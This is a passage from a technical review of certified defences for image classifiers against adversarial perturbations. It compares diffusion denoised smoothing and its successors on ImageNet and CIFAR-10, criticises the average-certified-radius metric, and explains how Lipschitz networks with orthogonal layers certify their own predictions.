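| 0.5 | 71.1% | 57% (MACER, Boosting) | +14.1 | 74.0% |
| 1.0 | 54.3% | 44.6% (Boosting) | +9.7 | 59.8% |
| 1.5 | 38.1% | 39.8% (DRT) | −1.7 | 47.0% |
| 2.0 | 29.5% | 30.4% (DRT) | −0.9 | 31.0% |
| 3.0 | 13.1% | 23.4% (DRT) | −10.3 | 19.0% |

Carlini and colleagues write that DDS beats every earlier certified defence on ImageNet up to radius 2. Their table supports this only at radii 0.5 and 1.0. DRT is slightly ahead at 1.5 and 2.0, though with 1,000 test images the margins could be chance. They also write that DDS falls 7 points short at radius 3, which matches the gap to SmoothAdv's 20% but not to DRT's 23.4%.

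The rerun's figures, however, would put DDS clearly in the lead at radius 1.5, level with DRT at 2.0 and still behind at 3.0. The two measurements at 1.5 differ by 9 points, more than the choice of test images would normally produce, so some detail of the set-up probably differed. Both measurements show a large gain at small radii and a deficit at radius 3.

With σ = 1.0, DDS labels 60.0% of clean images correctly and DRT 49.8%, but DRT certifies nearly half of its correct images at radius 3 and DDS only about a fifth. DDS certifies a smaller share because its votes are less unanimous. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the diffusion model sometimes fills in features of another class when the image is extremely noisy. Even a rare error of this kind is enough to lose a certificate at 3σ.

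The number of noisy copies may add to the deficit. With 100,000 copies, which Cohen and colleagues used, an image can be certified at 3σ despite about 100 votes for other classes, or one in a thousand. With 10,000 copies, the limit is 3 votes, or 0.3 in a thousand. An image on which the denoiser goes wrong once in 1,500 attempts would therefore usually be certified at 3σ with 100,000 copies but not with 10,000.

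### How much comes from the classifier's training data

DDS both introduced a better denoiser and replaced the ResNet-50 used in most earlier work with a much larger network pretrained on ImageNet-22k, which has about 22,000 categories. In Carlini and colleagues' comparison table, DDS is the only entry that uses extra data.

They tested the effect of the classifier on CIFAR-10, where training takes less compute. They compared a Wide-ResNet with 36 million parameters, trained only on CIFAR-10, with a vision transformer (ViT) with 87 million parameters, pretrained on the larger ImageNet dataset. They also fine-tuned both classifiers on CIFAR-10 images that had been noised and then denoised. The diffusion model, trained only on CIFAR-10, stayed the same.

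| Classifier | Extra data | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | no | 70.6% | 55.7% | 40.0% | 26.1% |
| ViT | yes | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |
| Wide-ResNet, fine-tuned | no | 76.7% | 63.8% | 49.5% | 36.4% |
| ViT, fine-tuned | yes | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |
| Best earlier method without extra data | no | 71.0% | 60.4% | 52.4% | 39.8% |

Without extra data or fine-tuning, DDS roughly ties the best earlier methods at radius 0.25 and trails them by almost 5 points at 0.5. Using the pretrained transformer adds about 7 points at 0.5. Fine-tuning the Wide-ResNet instead adds 8 points, which puts it, with no extra data, 3 points above the best earlier method at that radius. All four versions still trail the best earlier methods at 0.75 and 1.0.

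Carlini and colleagues attribute the transformer's advantage to its tolerance for the slightly unnatural images that a denoiser produces. That fits the table, since fine-tuning, which accustoms a classifier to such images, closes the gap completely. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) traces the problem to the diffusion model's errors in estimating the noise, which shift the images away from the distribution the classifier was trained on. The ablation cannot separate the effect of the data from that of the architecture, though, because the transformer and the Wide-ResNet also differ in size and design.

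There is less evidence on ImageNet. Xiao and colleagues ran DDS at σ = 0.25 with a Wide-ResNet-50-2 that was trained only on the standard 1,000 categories and labels 81.5% of ordinary images correctly. With DDS, it reached 73% accuracy with no perturbation and 67% at radius 0.25, compared with 77% and 76% for BEiT-L. The Wide-ResNet trails by 4 points with no perturbation but by 9 at radius 0.25, so the difference lies partly in how consistently the classifiers label noisy copies of the same image. Its 73% clean accuracy is still higher than that of any smoothed classifier before DDS.

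A considerable part of the gain at radius 0.5, from 57% to 71.1%, therefore likely comes from the classifier, so the gain overstates the contribution of the diffusion model alone. This does not weaken the certificates.

### Why one denoising step beats many

A diffusion model runs hundreds of times to generate a picture. Each step estimates the finished picture, then mixes this estimate with the current noisy picture and some fresh noise to match the next lower noise level. DDS stops after the first estimate, which saves a lot of computing time. Carlini and colleagues also found that classifiers are more accurate on one-step pictures than on pictures from the full process.

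Their explanation is that the noisy copy contains all the information the procedure will ever have about the original picture. Later steps cannot add to this information, and each addition of fresh noise can destroy some of it. The full process gives sharper pictures, but many of the fine details were never in the original. In examples with σ = 1.0, the one-step result is a blurred version of the original, while the full process produces a more photographic image that may show a different object.

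Two later theorems make the difference more precise. For a noisy picture y, many clean pictures x could have been the source. Xiao and colleagues show that an ideal full process draws one of them at random, with a probability density proportional to

p(x) · exp(−‖x − y‖₂² / 2σ²),

where p(x) is the density of x among natural pictures. Pictures that are common and close to y come up most often. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that the one-step estimate approximates the mean of this same distribution, with an error that shrinks as the diffusion model's training loss shrinks. An average of many sharp pictures is blurred, which accounts for the look of the one-step results.

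Suppose a noisy copy is compatible with a husky in 70% of cases and with a wolf in 30%. The full process produces a clear picture of a wolf in about 30% of runs, and each of those adds a vote for "wolf". The one-step estimate is a blend that looks mostly like a husky, and a classifier may label it "husky" every time. If all noisy copies were like this one, the vote share for "husky" would be 70% with the full process, which gives a radius of only 0.52σ, and could be close to 100% with the single step.

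Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet. At σ = 0.25, certified accuracy fell as the number of steps in the random process grew. They too attribute this to the added randomness, which makes the restored picture more likely to land in a region with the wrong label. Taking a majority vote over many restorations of the same noisy copy reverses the result but requires much more computation. Their variant of DDS builds on this vote.

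Further denoising steps cannot add information about the original picture, but a classifier trained on sharp photographs might still do better on a sharp restoration than on a blurred one. Carlini and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with EDM, a deterministic sampler by Karras and colleagues that turns the noisy picture into a clean one in 18 steps without adding fresh noise. The table gives the share of individual denoised pictures that each classifier labeled correctly.

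| Classifier | Denoising | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | one step | 81.3% | 64.0% | 35.8% |
| Wide-ResNet | EDM | 85.0% | 73.0% | 53.8% |
| ViT | one step | 84.9% | 71.6% | 50.8% |
| ViT | EDM | 86.1% | 73.1% | 54.0% |

The deterministic sampler outperforms the single step in every column, so the harm in the full process comes from the fresh noise rather than from repeated denoising. The Wide-ResNet benefits most. At σ = 1.0 it gains 18 points and matches the transformer, which suggests that blur was the main reason it had performed worse.

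These figures are accuracies on single denoised copies of small images, not certified accuracies, and Carlini and colleagues report no such figures for ImageNet. The sampler also runs the diffusion model 35 times per noisy copy, so the most compute-intensive part of the procedure takes 35 times as much compute.

### Why training on many noise levels helps

DDS uses a diffusion model as a plain one-step denoiser, and it is not obvious why this model should do better than the custom denoisers that Salman and colleagues trained for that purpose. One difference is that a custom denoiser is trained to remove noise of one fixed strength, while a diffusion model is trained on all strengths up to nearly pure noise.

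Carlini and colleagues isolated this factor by training seven diffusion models on CIFAR-10 with different ranges of noise. They used each for one-step denoising and measured how many of the denoised images the ViT labeled correctly. Six of the seven models appear here.

| Noise in training | Tested at σ = 0.25 | Tested at σ = 0.5 | Tested at σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 only | 79.0% | 16.2% | 9.8% |
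| 0.5 only | 14.5% | 60.1% | 15.4% |
| 1.0 only | 13.9% | 13.5% | 35.5% |
| 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 | 81.6% | 68.1% | 43.0% |
| everything from 0 to 1.0 | 84.0% | 71.6% | 46.0% |
| full diffusion range | 85.5% | 72.3% | 44.8% |

As expected, a denoiser trained at only one of the three noise levels (σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0) is almost useless at the other two. Surprisingly, it also does worse at its own level than a denoiser trained on the full range. At σ = 0.5, the classifier labels 60.1% of images correctly with the single-level denoiser and 72.3% with the full-range one, which saw that level far less often in training. Training on two other levels as well closes 8 points of the 12-point gap. Including very strong noise in training raises accuracy slightly at σ = 0.25 and 0.5 and lowers it by about a point at 1.0.

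A diffusion model trained in the ordinary way, for image generation, is a better denoiser for smoothing than a model trained for that exact task. Carlini and colleagues do not explain why. A single diffusion model also works at every noise level. Researchers had limited themselves to three levels because of the computation required. With DDS, they no longer need to retrain for each level, but they still have to repeat the certification.

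### What certification costs

The method is "free" only in that it requires no training. Carlini and colleagues report that the denoiser and classifier together take 1.5 seconds per image on an A100 graphics card, at a batch size of 32. If that is the time per noisy copy, the 10,000 copies needed for one certificate would take more than four hours (15,000 seconds), but if it is the time per batch of 32 copies, they would take just under eight minutes (313 batches, or about 470 seconds).

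Independent timings point to the second reading. Zhang, Chen and colleagues report that denoising 10,000 copies of one ImageNet picture in a single step took 553 seconds, and classifying them with a ResNet-50 took another 11 seconds. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) describes a later method in the same family that took about 4 minutes per picture, with 10,000 copies, on eight RTX 3090 cards in parallel. That is about 32 minutes of work for one card, far below four hours even though the RTX 3090 is slower than an A100.

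At 470 seconds per picture, the 1,000 test pictures take between five and six days on one A100 for a single noise level, and the full validation set of 50,000 would take about nine months. Each noisy copy takes about 47 milliseconds. Cohen and colleagues needed about 1 millisecond per copy in 2019, with a much smaller network and an older GPU. Almost all of the extra time is spent running the diffusion model, which took 98% of the total time in the measurement by Zhang, Chen and colleagues.

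Predicting an uncertified label from 100 noisy copies takes four batches, or roughly six seconds per image, compared with 0.15 seconds for the smoothed ResNet-50.

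## Attempts to improve on diffusion denoised smoothing since 2022

The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, so researchers can replace parts of DDS without a new proof. Some have used more computation to restore or classify each noisy copy, while others have fine-tuned the denoiser or the classifier. Choosing the noise level separately for each image, however, requires a new proof. *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Jeong and Shin, 2023) and *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) provide different ones.

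### Voting over many restorations

A full run of the diffusion process gives a sharp picture that sometimes shows the wrong object. DensePure, the variant of DDS by Xiao and colleagues, runs the process many times on the same noisy copy and takes a vote:

1. Run ten denoising steps, with fresh random noise between them, and classify the result.
2. Do this 40 times with different random numbers.
3. Count the most frequent label as this noisy copy's single vote.

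The rest is ordinary randomized smoothing. The base classifier can now give different labels for the same input, but the theorem depends only on the probability of each label, so the certificate stays valid.

In the earlier example, 70% of the noisy copy's restorations show a husky and 30% show a wolf, so "husky" wins a vote among 40 such restorations about 99% of the time. But if most restorations show the wrong object, voting makes the error more consistent.

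Xiao and colleagues compared DensePure on ImageNet with their own rerun of DDS, using the same diffusion model and the same BEiT-L classifier.

| L2 radius | Noise level | DDS, rerun | DensePure | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 74.0% | 77.8% | +3.8 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 59.8% | 67.0% | +7.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 47.0% | 54.6% | +7.6 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 31.0% | 42.2% | +11.2 |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 19.0% | 25.8% | +6.8 |

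Clean accuracy rose by only 2 to 3 points at each noise level, so most of the gain comes from more consistent votes. At radius 3, DensePure also exceeds DRT's 23.4%, which DDS did not reach.

Weaker classifiers benefit more from DensePure. With a Wide-ResNet trained only on the standard 1,000 categories, at σ = 0.25, it raised clean accuracy from 73% to 81% and certified accuracy at radius 0.75 from 48% to 61%. In Xiao and colleagues' ImageNet results at radius 0.25, DensePure with the Wide-ResNet reaches 72%, below the 76% of DDS with BEiT-L, although they write that DensePure with a convolutional network such as the Wide-ResNet outperforms DDS with a transformer.

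DensePure runs the diffusion model 400 times per noisy copy, while DDS runs it once. Zhang and colleagues measured 553 seconds per image for single-step denoising. At that rate, DensePure would need about 61 hours for one image, and three and a half years for 500 images on one graphics card. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge the amount of computation as a limitation and suggest a faster setting with two steps and ten restorations, which would still take about three hours per image.

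### Adding noise again after denoising

DiffSmooth, the method of Zhang and colleagues, uses extra classifier runs, which take far less compute than extra denoising. It denoises each copy once, as DDS does, then creates several versions of the result by adding fresh samples of weaker noise. A classifier trained on noisy images processes each version, and the class with the highest average confidence becomes the copy's vote. With a ResNet-50, each extra version adds about 11 seconds per image.

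The second noise matters because a classifier trained on noisy images performs below its best on denoised ones. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-110 trained with SmoothAdv and extra data had a certified accuracy of 63.2% at radius 0.5 without any denoiser. Simply placing a diffusion model in front of noise-trained classifiers gave 55.0%, and DiffSmooth gave 65.6%. The best strength for the second noise is close to σ for a network trained on plain Gaussian noise and about half of σ for one trained with SmoothAdv.

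Zhang and colleagues report that certified accuracy on ImageNet rose from 42.2% to 48.2% at radius 1.0 and from 36.0% to 53.0% at radius 1.5. A single classifier cannot have higher certified accuracy at 1.5 than at 1.0, because every image certified at 1.5 is also certified at 1.0. They tested both a ResNet-50 and BEiT-L, so the two final figures may come from different networks. Both starting points are also lower than those Carlini and colleagues reported for DDS (54.3% and 38.1%), so the improvements are not measured against the strongest earlier results.

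### Trying several noise levels in turn

The best σ differs between images, but the smoothing theorem assumes that σ stays fixed. If a perturbation changes the σ chosen for an image, the certificate no longer covers the resulting prediction.

Two earlier methods avoided this problem by storing a region and its σ for each test image as it arrived, so the prediction for one image could depend on which images came before it. Jeong and Shin instead try fixed noise levels in order, starting with the highest. If one label provably has more than half of the votes, the procedure returns it. Otherwise it moves to the next lower level, and it abstains if no level produces a majority.

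The certificate must guarantee that, for every perturbation within the radius, the returned label keeps its majority and no other label gains one at a higher noise level. Suppose the procedure finds no majority at σ = 1.0 and returns "husky" at σ = 0.5 with at least 95% of the votes. The vote at σ = 0.5 alone would give a radius of 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.95), or 0.82. If "wolf" had at most 30% of the votes at σ = 1.0, it cannot reach half within a distance of 1.0 × Φ⁻¹(0.7), or 0.52. The certified radius is the smaller of the two, 0.52.

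The main danger is a confident error at high noise, because the procedure then stops before it reaches a noise level at which classification is more accurate. Diffusion models make such errors when, for instance, the background suggests a particular class. Jeong and Shin therefore fine-tune the diffusion model itself. One training term rewards denoised images that the classifier labels correctly, and another penalizes cases where two noisy copies of an image produce the same wrong label. This is meant to spread the remaining errors across classes so that no wrong label gets a majority.

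Their ImageNet experiments use ViT-B/16, a smaller classifier than BEiT-L. It was pretrained with CLIP, a method that learns from pictures and their captions. The classifier labels 85.2% of ordinary images correctly.

| Method | Noise levels | Clean accuracy | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDS | 0.25 | 78.8% | 61.4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DDS | 0.5 | 65.8% | 52.2% | 38.6% | 23.6% | 0 |
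| DDS | 1.0 | 30.6% | 25.8% | 20.6% | 17.0% | 12.6% |
| Multi-scale | 0.25, 0.5, 1.0 | 69.0% | 42.4% | 26.6% | 19.0% | 14.6% |
| Multi-scale, fine-tuned denoiser | 0.25, 0.5, 1.0 | 72.5% | 44.0% | 27.5% | 19.9% | 14.1% |

Multi-scale smoothing more than doubles the clean accuracy of DDS at σ = 1.0 and still certifies large radii. Compared with DDS at σ = 0.5, its certified accuracy is 8 to 10 points lower at radius 0.5 and 11 to 12 points lower at radius 1.0. The apparent 2-point gain at radius 2.0 probably reflects some difference between the two test runs. It can't come from trying several noise levels, because with 10,000 noisy copies only σ = 1.0 can certify that radius, and an image labeled at that noise level receives the same radius as under DDS.

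One pass over an ImageNet image takes about five minutes, and an image may need up to three passes. Fine-tuning the diffusion model took about four days on eight V100 graphics cards.

One can instead fine-tune the classifier, as Carlini and colleagues did on CIFAR-10. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning* (2024) adds a step that uses the classifier's confidence to set aside denoised images that no longer show the original object. Jeong and Shin found that tuning the denoiser and tuning the classifier helped about equally on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 50.6% to 53.3% with a tuned denoiser, to 52.7% with a tuned classifier and to 53.5% with both. Tuning the classifier generally requires a separate version for each noise level. A single tuned denoiser works at every level and can be used with a classifier that is available only through a web service.

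Jeong and Shin also consider returning the ordinary classifier's label, without a certificate, when the procedure abstains. With that fallback, multi-scale smoothing with the tuned denoiser correctly labeled 83.2% of unperturbed ImageNet images, close to the undefended classifier's 85.2%. However, an attacker who can force an abstention would then face an undefended network.

### Certifying the choice of noise level

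Dual randomized smoothing predicts the noise level for each image and certifies that prediction too. On ImageNet, it works as follows:

1. Add noise with σ = 1.0 to many copies of the image and denoise each copy once. A ResNet-50, the estimator, votes on whether 0.5 or 1.0 is the better noise level for this image.
2. Turn the winning level's vote share into a radius R_σ with the usual formula. Within R_σ, no perturbation changes the chosen level.
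3. Add noise at the chosen level to fresh copies, denoise them, and let BEiT-L vote on the label. This gives a second radius, R_c.
4. Return the label with the smaller of the two radii.

Within the smaller radius, the noise level stays fixed, so the second vote is ordinary smoothing and its certificate applies. If the estimator chooses σ = 0.5 with 90% of its votes, R_σ is 1.28. If the classifier then gives the winning label 95% of its votes, R_c is 0.82, so the final radius is 0.82. If only 60% of the estimator's votes had gone to 0.5, R_σ and the final radius would both be 0.25, even with the same 95% vote on the label.

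Earlier proofs, which extended the Neyman–Pearson argument to two different noise distributions, had suggested that σ could hardly vary between images. Sun and colleagues instead use the fact that, wherever σ is locally constant, σΦ⁻¹(p) changes by at most the distance the image moves. Since either certificate may fail, they give each half of the permitted error probability. This reduces the radius only slightly, from 2.2900 to 2.2877 for an estimated vote share of 99% at σ = 1.0 with 100,000 copies.

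Training the estimator takes a lot of compute because it must learn which σ gives each training image the larger radius. Sun and colleagues first certified the ImageNet training images at the candidate noise levels, using only 100 copies per image, which still took 42 hours on 128 RTX 4090 cards. Training then took another 63 hours on eight cards. Finally, they fine-tuned BEiT-L on denoised images at the predicted noise levels, which took less than an hour.

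| Method | Noise levels | Clean accuracy | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDS | 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0 |
| DDS | 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Dual, without fine-tuning | 0.5, 1.0 | 67.8% | 54.6% | 40.4% | 28.0% | 15.6% |
| Multi-scale, fine-tuned denoiser | 0.5, 1.0 | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual, fine-tuned classifier | 0.5, 1.0 | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

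Sun and colleagues report gains over multi-scale smoothing of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. These are relative gains, equal to 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8 percentage points. At radius 2.0, multi-scale smoothing is 8 percentage points ahead.

Plain DDS at σ = 0.5 beats the dual method at the first three radii, even though its classifier was not fine-tuned. It certifies nothing at radius 2.0, but DDS at σ = 1.0 beats the dual method there by 7 points. One fixed noise level is therefore better for a user who knows which radius matters. The dual method suits someone who wants a single system for the whole range of radii and accepts a loss of about 4 points at 0.5 and 1.0.

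Certification on CIFAR-10 took 22.6 seconds per image with the dual method and 14.1 with ordinary smoothing, an overhead of 60%. On ImageNet the overhead is probably larger, since the diffusion model takes most of the time and both stages use it.

### Why the numbers are hard to compare

Four groups have measured DDS on ImageNet at σ = 0.5 with the same diffusion model.

| Measured by | Classifier | Clean accuracy | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
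|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | BEiT-L | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% |
| Xiao and colleagues | BEiT-L | 77.2% | not given | 59.8% | 47.0% |
| Sun and colleagues | BEiT-L | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% |
| Jeong and Shin | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 65.8% | 52.2% | 38.6% | 23.6% |

At radius 1.0 the results range from 38.6% to 59.8%, a spread three times as large as DensePure's gain over DDS. The choice of classifier explains much of this spread. Without a defence, the CLIP network is 3.4 points less accurate than BEiT-L, but with DDS the gap is at least 14 points at radius 1.0. Carlini and colleagues also ran BEiT-L on images enlarged to 512 × 512 pixels, while Jeong and Shin used 224 × 224.

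Results differ even with the same classifier. The rerun by Sun and colleagues is 2 to 3 points below the original at σ = 0.5 and 2 to 6 points below it at σ = 1.0. All their ImageNet accuracies are multiples of 0.2 points, which is consistent with 500 test images and therefore a standard error of about 2 points. Chance could explain the shortfall at σ = 0.5, but is less likely to explain the 6-point shortfall at σ = 1.0. The rerun by Xiao and colleagues is well above the original at radii 1.0 and 1.5. The number of noisy copies can also change results at radii near 3σ, and may have affected the comparison between DDS and DRT.

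Comparisons within one paper are more reliable if all methods are tested on the same images, but it isn't always certain that they were. Most of the certified accuracies that Jeong and Shin report for ImageNet are also consistent with a test set of 500 images. However, no count out of 500 gives the 72.5% or 19.9% reported for the tuned denoiser with three noise levels, so its small gains over the untuned version may partly reflect a different set of images.

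Jeong and Shin also object to comparing a single system that covers all radii with results that use the best σ for each radius, such as DensePure's five figures. To get such results, a user would have to know in advance which σ suits the image.

### Why the average radius can mislead

Some papers summarise a classifier by its average certified radius, the mean radius over all test images with misclassified images counted as zero. This avoids choosing a particular radius, but it can rank a much less accurate classifier higher. In the ImageNet experiments of Jeong and Shin, DDS has an average radius of 0.517 at σ = 0.25 and 0.538 at σ = 1.0. However, it labels 78.8% of clean images correctly at σ = 0.25 and only 30.6% at σ = 1.0, where it also certifies less than half as many images at radius 0.5.

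This can happen because of how the radius is calculated. At σ = 1.0, raising the correct label's share of the votes on an easy image from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.76 to its radius. Raising the share on a hard image from 50% to 78% adds about the same, although only the second change turns an undecided prediction into a correct one. Training can therefore raise the average radius by making votes on easy images more unanimous while neglecting hard ones. Sun, Mao, Müller and Vechev argue against the metric in a 2025 paper, *Average Certified Radius Is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*.

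The average radius can also fall after a useful change. When Jeong and Shin added the penalty for consistent errors to their fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 77.6% to 79.6%, but the average radius fell from 0.666 to 0.645.

### The record from 2022 to 2026

The table lists ImageNet results for the methods compared here, in order of publication. The multi-scale smoothing row uses noise levels 0.25 and 0.5, the version that performs best at these two radii.

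| Year | Method | L2 0.5 | L2 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DDS | 71.1% | 54.3% |
| November 2022 | DensePure | 77.8% | 67.0% |
| 2023 | Multi-scale smoothing | 54.6% | 39.8% |
| 2025 | Dual randomized smoothing | 60.6% | 48.0% |
| 2026 | Laplace-bridged smoothing | 58.2% | 46.5% |

The 2026 figures are estimates rather than valid certificates, for the reasons given earlier, and would not set a record even if valid. DiffSmooth's headline figures of 48.2% at radius 1.0 and 53.0% at radius 1.5 are also below DensePure's. The later entries don't mean that smoothing got worse, because multi-scale smoothing used a weaker classifier, and both it and the dual method aim to cover several radii with one system.

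DensePure's figures may be somewhat high, because the same experiments also gave DDS better results than those originally published. Adding DensePure's gains over DDS to the original DDS results gives certified accuracies of about 75% at radius 0.5 and 61.5% at radius 1.0. Either way, the highest certified accuracies in this comparison are DensePure's, from 2022, and the method needs days of computation per image.

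## Lipschitz networks: how a bounded network certifies itself

A Lipschitz network's scores can change only at a known maximum rate as its input changes, so one run gives both the label and a certified radius, whereas smoothing needs thousands of runs per image. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set this way in 0.4 seconds, compared with more than ten hours for smoothing.

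### From margin to radius

Let F(x) be the list of class scores that the network computes for image x. The network has Lipschitz constant L if, for every image and every perturbation δ,

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L ‖δ‖₂.

The label changes only if some rival class overtakes the winner. If the winner's score changes by a and the rival's by b, the winner's lead changes by a − b. The whole list of scores can move by a length of at most L‖δ‖₂, so a² + b² is at most L²‖δ‖₂². The worst case is an even split, in which the winner falls and the rival rises by L‖δ‖₂/√2 each, and the lead then shrinks by √2 · L‖δ‖₂. The label is therefore stable for every perturbation shorter than

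R = margin / (√2 · L),

where the margin is the highest score minus the second highest. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved this and built a training method on it.

With L = 1, the usual radius of 36/255 (about 0.141) requires a margin of √2 × 0.141, or about 0.2. If the network gives "husky" 0.9 and "wolf" 0.6, the margin is 0.3 and the certified radius is 0.21. A radius of 0.5 would require a margin of 0.71. Multiplying all scores by ten doesn't increase the certified radius, because it multiplies L by ten as well.

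Smoothing fits the same pattern, as Brau and colleagues point out. The limit on how fast Φ⁻¹(p) can change amounts to a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, and dividing the winner's lead in this quantity by 2/σ gives the radius of Cohen and colleagues. (The factor is 2 rather than √2 because the limit applies to each class separately.)

### Why the constants of layers multiply

If one layer can at most double the distance between two inputs and the next can at most triple it, the two together can at most multiply it by six. The product of the layers' constants is therefore an upper bound on L for the whole network. The constant of a linear layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix W, the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. Most activation functions, including ReLU, have constant 1. If a network adds the outputs of two branches, their constants add, so a skip connection around a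 1-Lipschitz layer gives a bound of 2 unless the network averages the branches.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is easy to compute but usually far larger than the network's true constant, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the direction the next stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse. Together they leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product bound is 4. The error compounds with depth. *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks* (Delattre and Cao, 2025) gives the example of a linear network with 110 layers, whose constant is about 235 and whose product bound is about 10¹⁰. Computing the exact constant of a general network is NP-hard.

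For an ordinary network on Tiny ImageNet, Leino and colleagues calculated a product bound of 22 million, while the steepest change that a search could find was 360. With that bound, certifying a radius of 36/255 would require a margin of several million.

Orthogonal weight matrices remove this slack. An orthogonal matrix W satisfies WᵀW = I, the identity matrix, and preserves the length of every vector, as rotations and reflections do. Its singular values, the factors by which it stretches its principal directions, all equal 1. The product bound of 1 is therefore exact for a stack of such layers, however their directions line up. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs must discard some directions, but it still doesn't lengthen any vector.

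The restriction rules out fewer functions than it may seem to. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) considered networks with a single output, weight matrices of spectral norm at most 1, and a slope of exactly 1 almost everywhere. They proved that one can replace every weight matrix in such a network with one whose singular values all equal 1 without changing the function.

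### Three ways to enforce the bound

**A penalty in the loss.** Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, add to the training loss the term

(β/2) ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

the sum of squared deviations from orthogonality, weighted by β/2. Brau and colleagues show that a gradient step on this term, with a suitable step size, turns each singular value s into s(3 − s²)/2. A value of 0.8 becomes 0.944, then 0.995, then 0.99997. But training can afford only a few such steps per update, and the classification loss pulls the weights away again. The weights end up close to orthogonal, with no strict bound. If each of 50 layers had a spectral norm of 1.01, the product would be 1.64, and an honest certificate would be 39% smaller than one that assumed L = 1.

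**A map from free parameters to admissible weights.** Training adjusts an unrestricted matrix θ, and the layer uses W = Φ(θ), where the map Φ returns only matrices with spectral norm at most 1. The simplest map divides θ by its spectral norm, but this sets only the largest singular value to 1 and may leave the others far below it. Two other maps give exactly orthogonal matrices. Both start from the skew-symmetric matrix A = θ − θᵀ (that is, Aᵀ = −A).

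The Cayley transform, which Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, brought to image classifiers, is

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

The inverse always exists, because the eigenvalues of a real skew-symmetric matrix are imaginary or zero, so none of them can cancel the 1 from I. To check orthogonality, note that transposing swaps I − A and I + A:

WᵀW = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A)(I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ = I,

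since the two middle factors commute. In two dimensions, A has a single free number a, and W is a rotation by 2·arctan(a). The value a = 1 gives a quarter turn. A half turn would need an infinite a, which illustrates a general gap: the transform cannot produce matrices with an eigenvalue of −1. Trockman and Kolter tried to fill the gap with random sign flips and found no improvement.

The matrix exponential is

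W = exp(A) = I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + …

The transpose of W = exp(A) is exp(−A), which is also its inverse, so W is orthogonal. In two dimensions, W is a rotation by exactly the angle a, which can be a half turn. But a computer has to cut the series off after finitely many terms. For a = 1, stopping after the A² term gives a matrix that lengthens vectors by 12%, while continuing to the A⁴ term brings the error below 1%.

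Three other maps trade exactness, cost and flexibility differently:

- AOL divides each column of θ by the square root of its total overlap with all columns, itself included. In symbols, W = θD^(−1/2), where D is diagonal with entries Dᵢᵢ = Σⱼ|θᵀθ|ᵢⱼ. This needs no inverse or series, but W is exactly orthogonal only if the columns of θ are already at right angles.
- BRO uses W = I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ. This matrix reverses every vector in the space spanned by the columns of θ and leaves vectors at right angles to that space alone, so it is exactly orthogonal. θ must have fewer columns than rows, since an invertible square θ would always give −I.
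- SLL builds the activation and a skip connection into the layer, which computes x − 2θD⁻¹ReLU(θᵀx + b) with the same D and a constant vector b. The layer as a whole is 1-Lipschitz, although it is not linear.

According to Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, AOL and SLL layers also become nearly orthogonal by the end of training.

**Optimisation along the set of orthogonal matrices.** The map Φ runs in every forward pass during training, and the gradient has to pass back through it. One can avoid this by starting with an orthogonal W and choosing updates that keep it orthogonal:

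W_new = W exp(−α Wᵀg).

Here α is the step size and g is the part of the loss gradient that points along the set of orthogonal matrices. Wᵀg is skew-symmetric, so its exponential is orthogonal. The product of two orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the update keeps W orthogonal. To reduce computation, Hu and colleagues use only the first few terms of the exponential's series, which suffice because each update is tiny. They also replace W with the nearest orthogonal matrix after each pass through the training data, because the truncation errors accumulate.

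### Convolutions

Most layers in these networks are convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image. A convolution is linear, but for 64 channels on a 32 × 32 grid its full matrix has 65,536 rows and as many columns. Making the kernel orthogonal does not guarantee that the whole convolution is orthogonal, because the patches the kernel covers at neighbouring positions overlap. For example, a 3 × 3 kernel with every entry equal to 1/3 has Euclidean length 1, yet it triples the brightness of a uniform image.

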